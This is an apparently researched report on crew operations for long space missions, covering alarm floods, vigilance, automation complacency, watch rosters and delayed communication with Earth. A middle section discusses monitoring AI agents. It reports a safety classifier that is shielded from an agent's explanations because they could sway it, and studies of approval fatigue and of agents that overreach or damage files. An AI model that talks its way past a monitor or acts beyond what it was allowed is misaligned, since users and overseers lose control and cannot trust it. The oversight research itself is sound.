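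Colcombe, in a dissertation supervised by Wickens, compared ordinary two-stage alerts with three-stage alerts, which give one signal for a possible hazard and another for a probable one. People received the alerts while doing a tracking task and a memory task. More false alarms made people worse at these tasks, and signalling how likely the hazard was did not make up for it. Sounds also pulled attention away from whatever else people were doing. A three-stage alert still interrupts people, though it may help them decide what to do next.

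Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned of aircraft getting too close, and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded.

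*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* likewise found that most alerts got no response, but this does not necessarily mean that controllers neglected them. Controllers are already watching the aircraft and can judge an alert at a glance, whereas the laboratory subjects had much less information. A Mars crew who were asleep or repairing a pump would be more like the laboratory subjects, unless their displays let them check an alarm as quickly as a controller checks a radar screen.

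Astronauts seem to take every emergency alarm seriously. Crews responded to the false alarms of 2009 and 2015 as if they were real, and Tingle describes the same attitude to alarms set off by dust. Crews train intensively for these few alarms, and the danger of ignoring a real one is obvious. Alert fatigue is more likely with warnings and cautions, which are more frequent and seldom lead to anything, even though a real emergency may begin with one.

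### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

Refineries and chemical plants have the most experience of managing alarms in bulk. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, who chair the committee behind the main American standard, ISA-18.2, give benchmarks for the average number of alarms per operator:

| Alarms per hour | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | very likely acceptable |
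| About 12 | about the most that an operator can manage |
| More than 30 | very likely too demanding |

They concede that not everyone agrees with these numbers, which also depend on how complicated each response is. Their article cites the 2009 edition of the standard, but the 2016 edition keeps the benchmarks of 6 and 12. The 2016 edition also describes an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

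On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel stayed shut while operators kept pumping more in. About five hours after the disturbance began, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes two operators had faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The plant's designers had given 87% of its alarms high priority, so the ranking was almost useless to the operators. Their screens also had no overview to show that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

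The operators had hours to find the shut valve, but the alarms made it harder to do so. The alarms did not cause the explosion, and a quieter control room might not have prevented it.

The danger for a crew is a burst of alarms rather than the average rate. The station averages 2.4 class 2 alarms a month, thousands of times below the industrial limits. Those limits also assume an operator who sits at a console for a whole shift, whereas astronauts sleep, exercise and do experiments. The cooling-loop fault would give a Mars crew more than 30 alarms in half an hour, double the rate that Dunn and Sands call too demanding. A monthly average would not show this burst, so planners should test an alarm system on its worst ten minutes.

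### Five remedies, and what each can hide

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that need no response. Under the industrial definition, a signal that only makes an operator aware of a condition belongs on a separate list of alerts. Dunn and Sands say that a review of this kind often removes half of a plant's alarms. But a signal that needs no action by itself may confirm or rule out a serious fault. In 2015, controllers diagnosed the false ammonia alarm from readings that weren't alarms. Designers should therefore remove such signals from the alarm list but keep the data where the crew can find it in seconds.

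If a power unit fails and 20 devices lose power, one message about the power unit is more useful than 20 about the devices. But grouping alarms this way can hide a second, unrelated fault if its alarm resembles one that the first fault would cause. The station's written procedures already assume one failure at a time, so a grouped display could make a second fault even easier to miss. The display should list any alarm that the supposed cause doesn't explain, and any expected alarm that hasn't sounded.

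Ranking helps when several groups remain. Dunn and Sands base priority on how soon the operator must act and what harm the operator can prevent. In some plants this method changed 80% of the priorities, mostly downwards. It relies on the other protections working. A high-level alarm on a tank, for example, gets a low rank if an automatic cut-off will stop the flow anyway. If the cut-off has failed without anyone noticing, the low-ranked alarm is the last warning before the tank overflows. The ranking is only safe if a failed cut-off sets off its own alarm, which then raises the rank of the high-level alarm. There is also a limit to how many ranks people can tell apart by sound. Begault and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can easily learn up to four alarm sounds but find a fifth, sixth or seventh far harder.

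Delays can reduce "chattering", in which an alarm repeatedly sounds and clears as a reading hovers around the threshold. Some plants have had more than 100,000 of these alarms in a day. An off-delay keeps an alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal, and 60 seconds can turn a whole burst into one alarm. This doesn't make the warning any later, though it can hide a recurring fault. An on-delay holds the alarm back for a set time in case the reading is a blip, which leaves the crew less time to act before the fault takes effect. If a leak gave the crew of a small cabin 80 seconds, a 30-second on-delay would use more than a third of that time.

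The last remedy is to suppress alarms that make no sense in the system's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has switched off. Dunn and Sands cite a survey in which about 30% of the alarms that had been active for more than a day came from equipment that nobody was using. Suppression goes wrong when the software misidentifies the state, or when the state changes and the alarm stays suppressed. Some plants have left alarms out of service for years.

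Controllers can either inhibit or suppress a caution on the station. If they inhibit it, the central computer stops processing it. A suppressed caution still appears on the laptops and on the ground, but without the lights and tones that would wake the crew. Suppression is better while the crew sleeps, as long as somebody or something is still reading the screen. Every suppressed alarm should have an expiry time, and the crew should review the list at every watch change.

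### Explanations and requests from AI

An AI assistant can do much of the grouping and ranking during a fault, instead of relying on rules that engineers wrote years earlier. In the ammonia scenario by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the assistant asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd noises before leaving the module. If nobody did, the diagnostic software ranks a real leak as less likely but keeps the crew isolated, because wrongly ruling out a leak would be so dangerous. This is better than the first all-clear in 2015, when the absence of signs of a leak was enough to send the crew back.

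The new danger is a confident explanation that is wrong. Thirty separate alarms are tiring but make it obvious that something is unexplained, while one fluent sentence attributing them to a faulty sensor can end the search for a cause. Language models are good at producing such sentences. Anthropic's engineers hid the agent's own explanations from the classifier that checks its commands because they feared the explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision. In their tests, a version that could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions performed worse. A tired crew member is probably no harder to persuade than the classifier. The assistant should therefore show the readings first, then its explanation and whatever evidence would prove that explanation wrong.

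AI agents also create a new kind of alarm when they ask for permission. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so people learn to say yes, which is known as approval fatigue. The arithmetic is the same as for the gas detector, and there is now good evidence of the effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests deserve approval, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

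The testers stopped the command only 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the check had allowed, so putting a person behind it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. People whose air supply is at stake would surely read more carefully. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were the same throughout.

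Independent research also finds that people approve too much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these excessive actions. A second group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid whole categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They faced fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

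Reducing the number of approval requests is not enough if people still can't tell which ones matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust. It also suggests that requests should state whether the user can recover from the action.

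Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. It's still a reason to ask a crew to approve one plan for restarting a cooling pump instead of 12 separate commands, as long as the assistant has to ask again if it departs from the plan.

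Nobody has measured approval fatigue in a crew on a long mission. Until somebody does, planners should assume that a crew member's approval provides very little protection once requests become routine. If the assistant can gather information and take easily reversible steps without asking, the crew will face only a few requests, about actions they can't undo. For each request, the assistant should explain in plain words what will change, what evidence supports the action and how long the crew have to decide.

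## Staffing the watch: attention, workload and rest

An alarm helps only if someone rested enough to deal with it is awake or can wake up in time. Some faults also set off no alarm, because automation can hide a problem by compensating for it until it no longer can, as Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation*. For example, fans can speed up to make up for a clogging filter. Planners therefore usually want a person on watch as well, but research on attention suggests that having someone watch a screen for a whole shift works badly.

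### Why people miss rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

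Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such studies. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped a great deal. Planners should therefore schedule breaks and not rely much on reminders to stay alert.

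Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may want more evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking for a while. If watchkeepers are holding back doubtful reports, promising not to blame them for false alarms would help. Breaks are worthwhile whichever explanation is right.

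These results are hard to turn into a watch length for a spacecraft. Typical experiments had about 30 signals an hour, while the space station has had about 29 class 2 alarms a year. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so they could do worse on a real watch. But the laboratory signals were often faint and brief, whereas a wrong pressure reading usually stays on the screen until someone notices it. Complexity has had inconsistent effects. In some experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they still missed signals. In another, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal.

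Half an hour of concentrated watching is still a sensible limit. Bainbridge accepted roughly that figure and concluded that automatic alarms had to do the basic monitoring for rare faults. The case for this is even stronger now that software can compare thousands of readings continuously. The person on watch is there to respond to alarms and to check from time to time that the software still works.

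### Trusting automation that rarely fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people check automation while doing other work. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the other systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the automation caught stayed either high or low throughout some sessions and switched between high and low every ten minutes in others.

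After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching what the automation missed if its reliability was steady. But when they had nothing else to do, they caught the misses very efficiently, whether the reliability was steady or not. An astronaut who glances at the life-support display during a repair is therefore more likely to overlook a miss than one who is only watching the display. The remedy is to set aside short periods when somebody's only job is checking. Deliberately varying the automation's reliability would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge points out, operators would stop trusting it.

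Bainbridge was mainly concerned with what happens after a failure. A practised plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so a practised operator can lose this ability after years of only watching. And when an operator has to take over from automation, something is usually wrong with the plant as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

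Knowledge fades in the same way. Many operators in 1983 had learned by running their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would lack that experience. A Mars crew might never have had it. Operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an astronaut just woken by an alarm can't do.

Her solution was to have operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator. Keeping a log is a poor substitute because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. She also observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

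In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They measured, on a scale from −1 to +1, how consistently each result rose or fell as automation increased.

| Result | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
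| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this step, the first two correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. This gives some support for having an AI assistant collect and explain the evidence while the crew choose what to do, at least when they have time to choose.

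Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found people looking away from the road much more often, while others did not. The direction of the 2014 results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

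### Supervising current AI

Recent studies of people who supervise AI agents mostly agree with the older research. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

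A visible failure kept participants alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, though the 11 tasks came from just six people.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's case for practice by hand. A crew member who understands the cooling system would probably catch more of the AI's mistakes than one who has only used the AI a lot.

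This experiment gives little support for monitoring watchkeepers to detect lapses. People who found the hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so an idle keyboard may mean that someone is thinking. Heart and breathing measurements from a wristwatch did not distinguish the two groups.

People who supervise agents often take shortcuts because the agents produce more than anyone can read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers treated an agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, relied on test results and skimmed the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the extreme case "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions. These shortcuts are reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but they are dangerous if the plan and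 the tests share the same error.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears away the skills it requires. They want employers to rotate overseers, preserve their skill in the underlying work and train them to recognise fatigue. Their argument draws on earlier studies, and nobody seems to have followed people supervising current AI through months of long watches.

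### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich proposed these measures for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood developed the equation relating them to fan-out in *Fan-out*.

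Each machine goes through a cycle of neglect followed by interaction. The supervisor is needed only for the interaction, so the number of machines that fit into one cycle is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a rover can drive on its own for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can handle 12/3 + 1 = 5 rovers. If the supervisor needs an extra minute each time to work out where the rover is and what it was doing, each interaction takes 4 minutes and the number falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4. A signal delay also lengthens each interaction.

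Better autonomy may help less than it seems to, because a supervisor who has been away for longer may have more to catch up on. If neglect time doubles to 24 minutes and interaction time stays at 4, fan-out rises to 7, but if interaction time rises to 6 minutes, fan-out is only 5. The supervisor also has to divide attention among several machines. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or with cluttered displays.

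Fan-out is an upper limit, and the safe number of machines is lower. At fan-out, the supervisor is busy every minute, and machines avoid waiting only if they need help in perfect rotation. In practice they need help at irregular times, so queues form. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect time averages 12 minutes and interaction time averages 4, both vary randomly, and the supervisor handles requests in the order they arrive.

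| Machines | Chance that the supervisor is already busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 min | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0 min | 7% |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 min | 18% |
| 4 | 65% | 4.2 min | 31% |
| 5 | 79% | 6.5 min | 47% |

At the calculated fan-out of four rovers, nearly a third of requests wait more than five minutes. That delay may not matter if a waiting rover stays still. But if a waiting rover can harm someone within five minutes, even two rovers could be too many without automatic protection.

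The model also assumes that the machines ask for help independently. A failed relay or a bad software update can stop all of them together, and the last one then waits while the supervisor deals with all the others. To keep that wait within a limit, the planner needs:

number of machines ≤ longest safe wait / interaction time + 1

If all the machines fail at once and each interaction takes 4 minutes, one operator can handle two machines with a 5-minute limit on waiting, or four with a 12-minute limit. A planner should calculate how many machines the operator can handle both in the ordinary queue and in a simultaneous failure, then use the smaller number. A second operator on call could allow more machines, but only if that person can take over quickly enough.

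Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a much higher ratio of cars to assistants. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. At more than 400,000 rides a week, each assistant covered about 34 rides an hour, which leaves less than two minutes per ride. Assistants can cover this many because the cars do the driving and the assistants only advise. The ratio is weak evidence of how many machines a person could rescue at once.

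### Night work, sleep and the Martian day

Somebody has to be on duty at night, when people are least alert. Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk also rose over successive nights and was more than a third higher on the fourth night than on the first. Most shift workers go home in daylight and sleep while their neighbours are awake. A spacecraft crew can set their own lighting and keep the same hours every day, which should make night work easier.

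Astronauts sleep too little even without a night watch. Barger and colleagues (2014) measured the sleep of 64 astronauts on the space shuttle and 21 on the space station. The astronauts averaged about six hours a night, although NASA scheduled eight and a half. About three-quarters took sleeping pills at some point in the flight. An emergency alarm might therefore wake several people who are short of sleep and sedated, so a crew should agree each night who will go without pills.

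Teams on Earth that control Mars landers and rovers often keep Martian time for the first months of a mission, because many of these machines run on sunlight or do most of their work by day. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than Earth's, so a shift that starts at 8 a.m. one day starts at about 8:40 the next and at about 8 p.m. after 18 days. After about 36 days, it starts at 8 a.m. again.

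The team for NASA's Phoenix lander lived this way for 78 days in 2008. Barger and colleagues (2012) offered everyone training in managing sleep and fatigue, and gave 19 volunteers blue-light panels to help shift their body clocks. The volunteers kept diaries, wore wrist monitors, took performance tests and gave urine samples that showed the timing of their body clocks.

The body clocks of 87% of participants adapted to the Martian day. People slept about 6.0 hours when their body clock matched their schedule, which is still short, and 4.9 hours when it didn't. Performance and alertness declined in people who had been awake for 21 hours or more. The trial showed that most people can follow a Martian day with help, but not how much the help contributed, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

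A crew living on Mars would have the Martian sun to set their body clocks, but colleagues on Earth working Mars hours would drift out of step with local daylight. A control centre can avoid this by keeping several teams on fixed Earth shifts, though that requires more staff and more handovers.

### Isolation, boredom and strain

Much of the evidence on strain comes from analog missions, in which volunteers live in a sealed habitat as if they were in space. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) covers 64 people in five series of these missions. Fifty-two spent 45 days in a NASA habitat in Houston. The other 12, in two crews of six, spent four or eight months in a Russian habitat.

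The volunteers rated the support they received on a scale from 6 to 42. The average fell by about 0.02 points a day, which is less than a point over 45 days but about 4.5 points over eight months. Support from crewmates held up better than support from outside, and only crewmate support was related to how stressed people felt in the evening. Stress may also make people see their crewmates as less supportive, so the study doesn't establish which causes which. The link is still a good reason to avoid rosters that keep crewmates apart.

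One of the NASA series limited sleep to five hours on weekdays and eight at weekends to test the effects of sleep loss. That comes to 5.9 hours a night, about what astronauts have averaged in orbit.

Crews may also stop telling controllers about their difficulties. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, studied the crew on the four-month Russian mission. The crew had 320 phone conversations with the control centre in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten. They also mentioned fewer problems and made fewer requests. This may be a healthy sign that they had learned to cope, but a controller who hears no complaints can't tell whether a crew is coping or keeping its difficulties to itself.

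Over time, one of the six people showed more negative emotion in video messages, another showed more joy, and three became less expressive. From the second month, all six spoke at a higher pitch in the evening than in the morning, probably because of fatigue. Because people reacted differently and an average of only six means little, comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour is more useful than averaging across the crew.

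Each setting leaves out something important. A volunteer in Houston, for example, can leave if something goes badly wrong. In *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues (2023) list effects that researchers have studied little or not at all, such as those of long exposure to radiation, the impossibility of rescue, and losing sight of Earth. They also treat how fast skills fade on long missions as an open question.

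Polar stations are dangerous and isolated, but their crews are larger and do different work. Palinkas and colleagues (2004) interviewed 313 people who had spent the winter at two American stations in Antarctica, and about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Drone crews are closer to control-room operators. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators in the US Air Force and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Drone crews may watch people die on screen and then drive home to their families, and a mining truck operator would rarely see anything comparable. The two studies measured different conditions in different ways, so their percentages can't show which job is harder.

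Boredom is an ordinary problem on watch. Bainbridge described watching automation as "very boring but very responsible" when the operator has no chance to keep up the skills the job demands. At one plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A planner could respond by giving the watchkeeper some real work.

### A roster for a crew of four

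The roster below is an example for a ship on the way to Mars, and no crew has tested it. It divides the crew of four into two pairs, A with B and C with D, so that at least two people are always awake and all four are awake together for seven hours a day.

| Ship's time | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00–06:30 | In bed | One on watch, one as backup |
| 06:30–07:30 | Get up, eat, take over the watch at 07:00 | Brief A and B, eat, get ready for bed |
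| 07:30–16:00 | One on watch, one as backup | In bed |
| 16:00–22:00 | One watch each; practice, exercise, joint repairs, shared meal | One watch each; practice, exercise, joint repairs, shared meal |

Each watch lasts 90 minutes, and each person does four a day, or six hours. For the first 20 minutes, the watchkeeper does nothing but check the ship, including comparing some readings with independent instruments and asking what the automation has changed since the last check. For the remaining 70 minutes, the watchkeeper can do light work that is easy to interrupt, within reach of the controls.

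The backup can eat, exercise or make simple repairs, but must be able to reach the watchkeeper within a minute or two, so they can't take sleeping pills, wear a spacesuit or work behind a closed hatch. Nobody sleeps during a spacewalk, and the crew catch up on sleep afterwards. Except in an emergency, anyone who has been awake for 16 hours comes off watch, five hours before the point at which the Phoenix team's performance declined.

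Everyone practises for half an hour a day. On some days they manually run a system that can safely tolerate mistakes, and on others they diagnose a simulated fault without the AI assistant. The pairs keep the same hours for months, because swapping shifts would move everyone's body clock by nine and a half hours.

The roster takes up most of the crew's working time. Four people have 96 hours a day between them. Suppose each spends 8.5 hours in bed, 2.5 exercising and 3.5 on meals, washing and free time. That leaves 38 working hours across the crew. The watch takes 24 of them and practice takes 2, so 12 hours remain for work that needs full attention, or 3 hours per person. The crew would have to drop most experiments and some planned maintenance. The watchkeeper can do records, stock counts and other light work during part of the nearly 19 hours a day not spent on full checks.

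A crew can spend less time on watch by sleeping at the same time, with alarms to wake them and one person on call. The person on call may be groggy for up to half an hour and then need another 15 to 30 minutes to understand the situation. If safing can keep the ship safe for an hour after any likely fault, this arrangement is reasonable for the quiet months of the voyage. It frees 8.5 hours a day for other work and lets the whole crew share their waking hours. The full roster is better for the first weeks in a new ship, for the approach to Mars, and after any fault that leaves a vital system without a backup. If one of the four falls ill, the other three would each have to stand watch for eight hours a day, so they should return to the on-call arrangement as soon as the ship's condition allows.

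## Talking with distant controllers across a delay

A rested watchkeeper who finds a fault will usually still want advice from Earth. Even if the advice comes too late for the first decision, it may help with later ones. But a signal delay also disrupts habits that people rely on in conversation without noticing, such as stopping when the other person speaks and assuming that a reply is about the last thing they said.

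### How a delayed conversation goes wrong

Parisi and colleagues rewrote the Apollo 16 controllers' warning about dust in the cabin as it might have gone with a 6-second one-way delay. The timeline below shows how such a warning can get muddled. It assumes that a controller takes two seconds to react and that the astronaut is talking about something else.

| Time | On the Moon | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
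| 0 s | An astronaut starts the dusty job | Nobody can see it yet |
| 6 s | He carries on | Controllers see him start |
| 8 s | He says "okay" to his crewmate | A controller tells him to stop |
| 14 s | He hears the warning and answers | The controller hears "okay" |
| 20 s | He has stopped | The controller hears the real answer |

When messages take six seconds each way, a controller on Earth can't hear a reply to a warning until at least 12 seconds after sending it. An "okay" that arrives after six seconds sounds like an answer, but the crew said it before the warning reached them. If the controller gets worried and repeats the warning, the repeat may overlap with the real answer.

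Even Apollo's much shorter delay was sometimes too long. On Apollo 16, a camera clearly showed John Young about to tear out the cable of a heat-flow experiment, but controllers had no time to stop him (Rader, Reagan and colleagues, 2015, *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*). Young had pointed out the cable problem before the flight, but nobody had acted on it. The manufacturer fixed the design for Apollo 17, which protected the cable better than a warning from Earth could.

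When the delay is minutes long, people talk over each other less but lose track of which reply belongs to which question. San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes students who played a spacecraft crew and a NASA engineer, with a 5-minute one-way delay. When they sent two messages on different subjects, they couldn't tell which one the first reply answered. They also forgot when they had sent messages. About six minutes into a ten-minute wait, some assumed a message was lost and sent it again, which added to the confusion.

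Advice can also be out of date by the time it arrives, because the crew may have changed something in the meantime. Each side then acts on its own picture of the situation, and each action makes the other side's picture less accurate. Parisi and colleagues cite a lesson from NASA's simulated missions that the two pictures "can and will diverge rapidly" in an emergency.

People may not notice misunderstandings across a delay while they are happening. Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023) quotes a crew member from a simulated mission in NASA's undersea habitat off Florida, who had reviewed recordings of the crew's exchanges with mission control. The two sides had been "talking past each other" and taking replies as answers to completely different questions, but this became clear only in the later analysis. So a crew's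 belief that communication went well is weak evidence that it did.

### Delays of a few seconds

Researchers have done very little work on the delays that crews will face first, at the Moon. A 2024 review by Parisi and colleagues covered 32 experiments from 22 papers. Of those experiments, 28 used one-way delays between 30 seconds and 22 minutes, and only one used delays in the lunar range. In that experiment, air traffic controllers talked to people playing the pilots of uncrewed aircraft, and rated the exchanges as less acceptable with a 5-second verbal delay than with a 1-second one. The review also found 92 simulated missions. Only one had included a delay as short as those expected at the Moon, and nobody had published findings from that part of the mission.

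The 2025 update, *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), covers 52 experiments. Only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and also tested the effect of delay, and two of those used lunar delays. In one reassuring result that the update summarises, an expert guided novices to usable ultrasound images despite a 2.5-second one-way delay. But more complicated scans might suffer, and the delay at the Moon may be several times longer than that.

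Braided Communications, which sells a tool for delayed conversation, tested how well ordinary conversation works across a delay. Six pairs of volunteers, mostly aerospace medicine students, each had two 20-minute voice conversations about a space emergency, with one-way delays between 3 and 25 seconds. Ratings generally fell as the delay grew, but some people unexpectedly found the shortest delays harder than those of around 15 seconds. One explained that a short delay felt so close to a normal conversation that the pair fell back on short remarks and talked over each other.

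That dip is clear only when one pair's unusually good scores are left out, so it may not be real. Karasinski and colleagues describe field trials of simulated Mars spacewalks that hint at a similar pattern at much longer delays. The support team made more frantic decisions with a one-way delay of 5 minutes than with a longer one, apparently because they still hoped to influence the astronauts directly. At any distance, it may help to agree beforehand which decisions controllers will stop trying to influence.

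NASA has designed the experiment that would best answer the lunar question, but the results do not seem to have been published. In *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, pairs were to do a spaceflight task, one person acting as crew and the other as flight controller, with one-way delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds. NASA has released results for the same six delays, but in family video calls. For *Fly Me to the Moon*, Dev, Moody and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 people resembling astronauts, each of whom had six weekly calls with a relative. Every delay made communication worse, and from 8 seconds upwards the calls also did less for people's well-being and relationships. A crew repairing a pump might have trouble with shorter delays than these, because a family call has no deadline and nobody gets hurt if a sentence is missed.

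NASA's flight operations staff consider delay a lower-priority concern at the Moon, according to Karasinski and colleagues. They may be right about planned work. There is hardly any evidence on whether delay matters for fast procedures like the Apollo 13 power-up, so a crew should practise these at the longest forecast delay before relying on spoken guidance from Earth.

### Delays of a minute or more

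In the most realistic study, three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 support staff did ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second one-way delay (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*). During the delayed tasks, the astronauts reported lower well-being and both groups reported worse communication, according to Karasinski and colleagues' summary of the results. Participants also described stress and frustration.

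Those effects appeared even though the tasks were undemanding. The four delayed tasks were weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading rubbish into a cargo ship and replacing a piece of research equipment. The delay applied to voice, text and video but not to telemetry, so controllers could still watch the station's systems live. The astronauts thought there had been too few tasks and wanted the study to include ones with more back-and-forth, as well as emergencies. However, three of the six undelayed tasks were scientific experiments and none of the delayed ones were, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the result.

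*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a 2012 trial in a simulated spacecraft in Houston. Crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities with support from eight flight controllers. The trial included equipment failures and medical emergencies. It compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds, first with the voice calls and static documents that the space station uses, and then with better tools, including text messages, software that diagnosed faults and suggested procedures, and a display that showed controllers which step the crew had reached.

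At the longer delay, the crews completed about one fewer activity out of 12. The delay had a clearer effect on workload, which they rated on a scale from 1 to 10, with 3 or below counting as satisfactory. The crews' average rating rose from about 3.3 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds without the tools, but did not rise with them. Controllers reported a higher workload at the longer delay with or without the tools, though that result was only marginally significant. One crew member explained that people moved on to other jobs while waiting for an answer and then lost their place in the procedure.

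Practice may explain some of the improvement, because each crew had already worked through the same scenario at the same delay before getting the tools. Frank and colleagues also think they underestimated the harm from the delay. The systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's, so people could finish their tasks by trying harder. A crew dealing with a real cooling failure would have much less spare effort.

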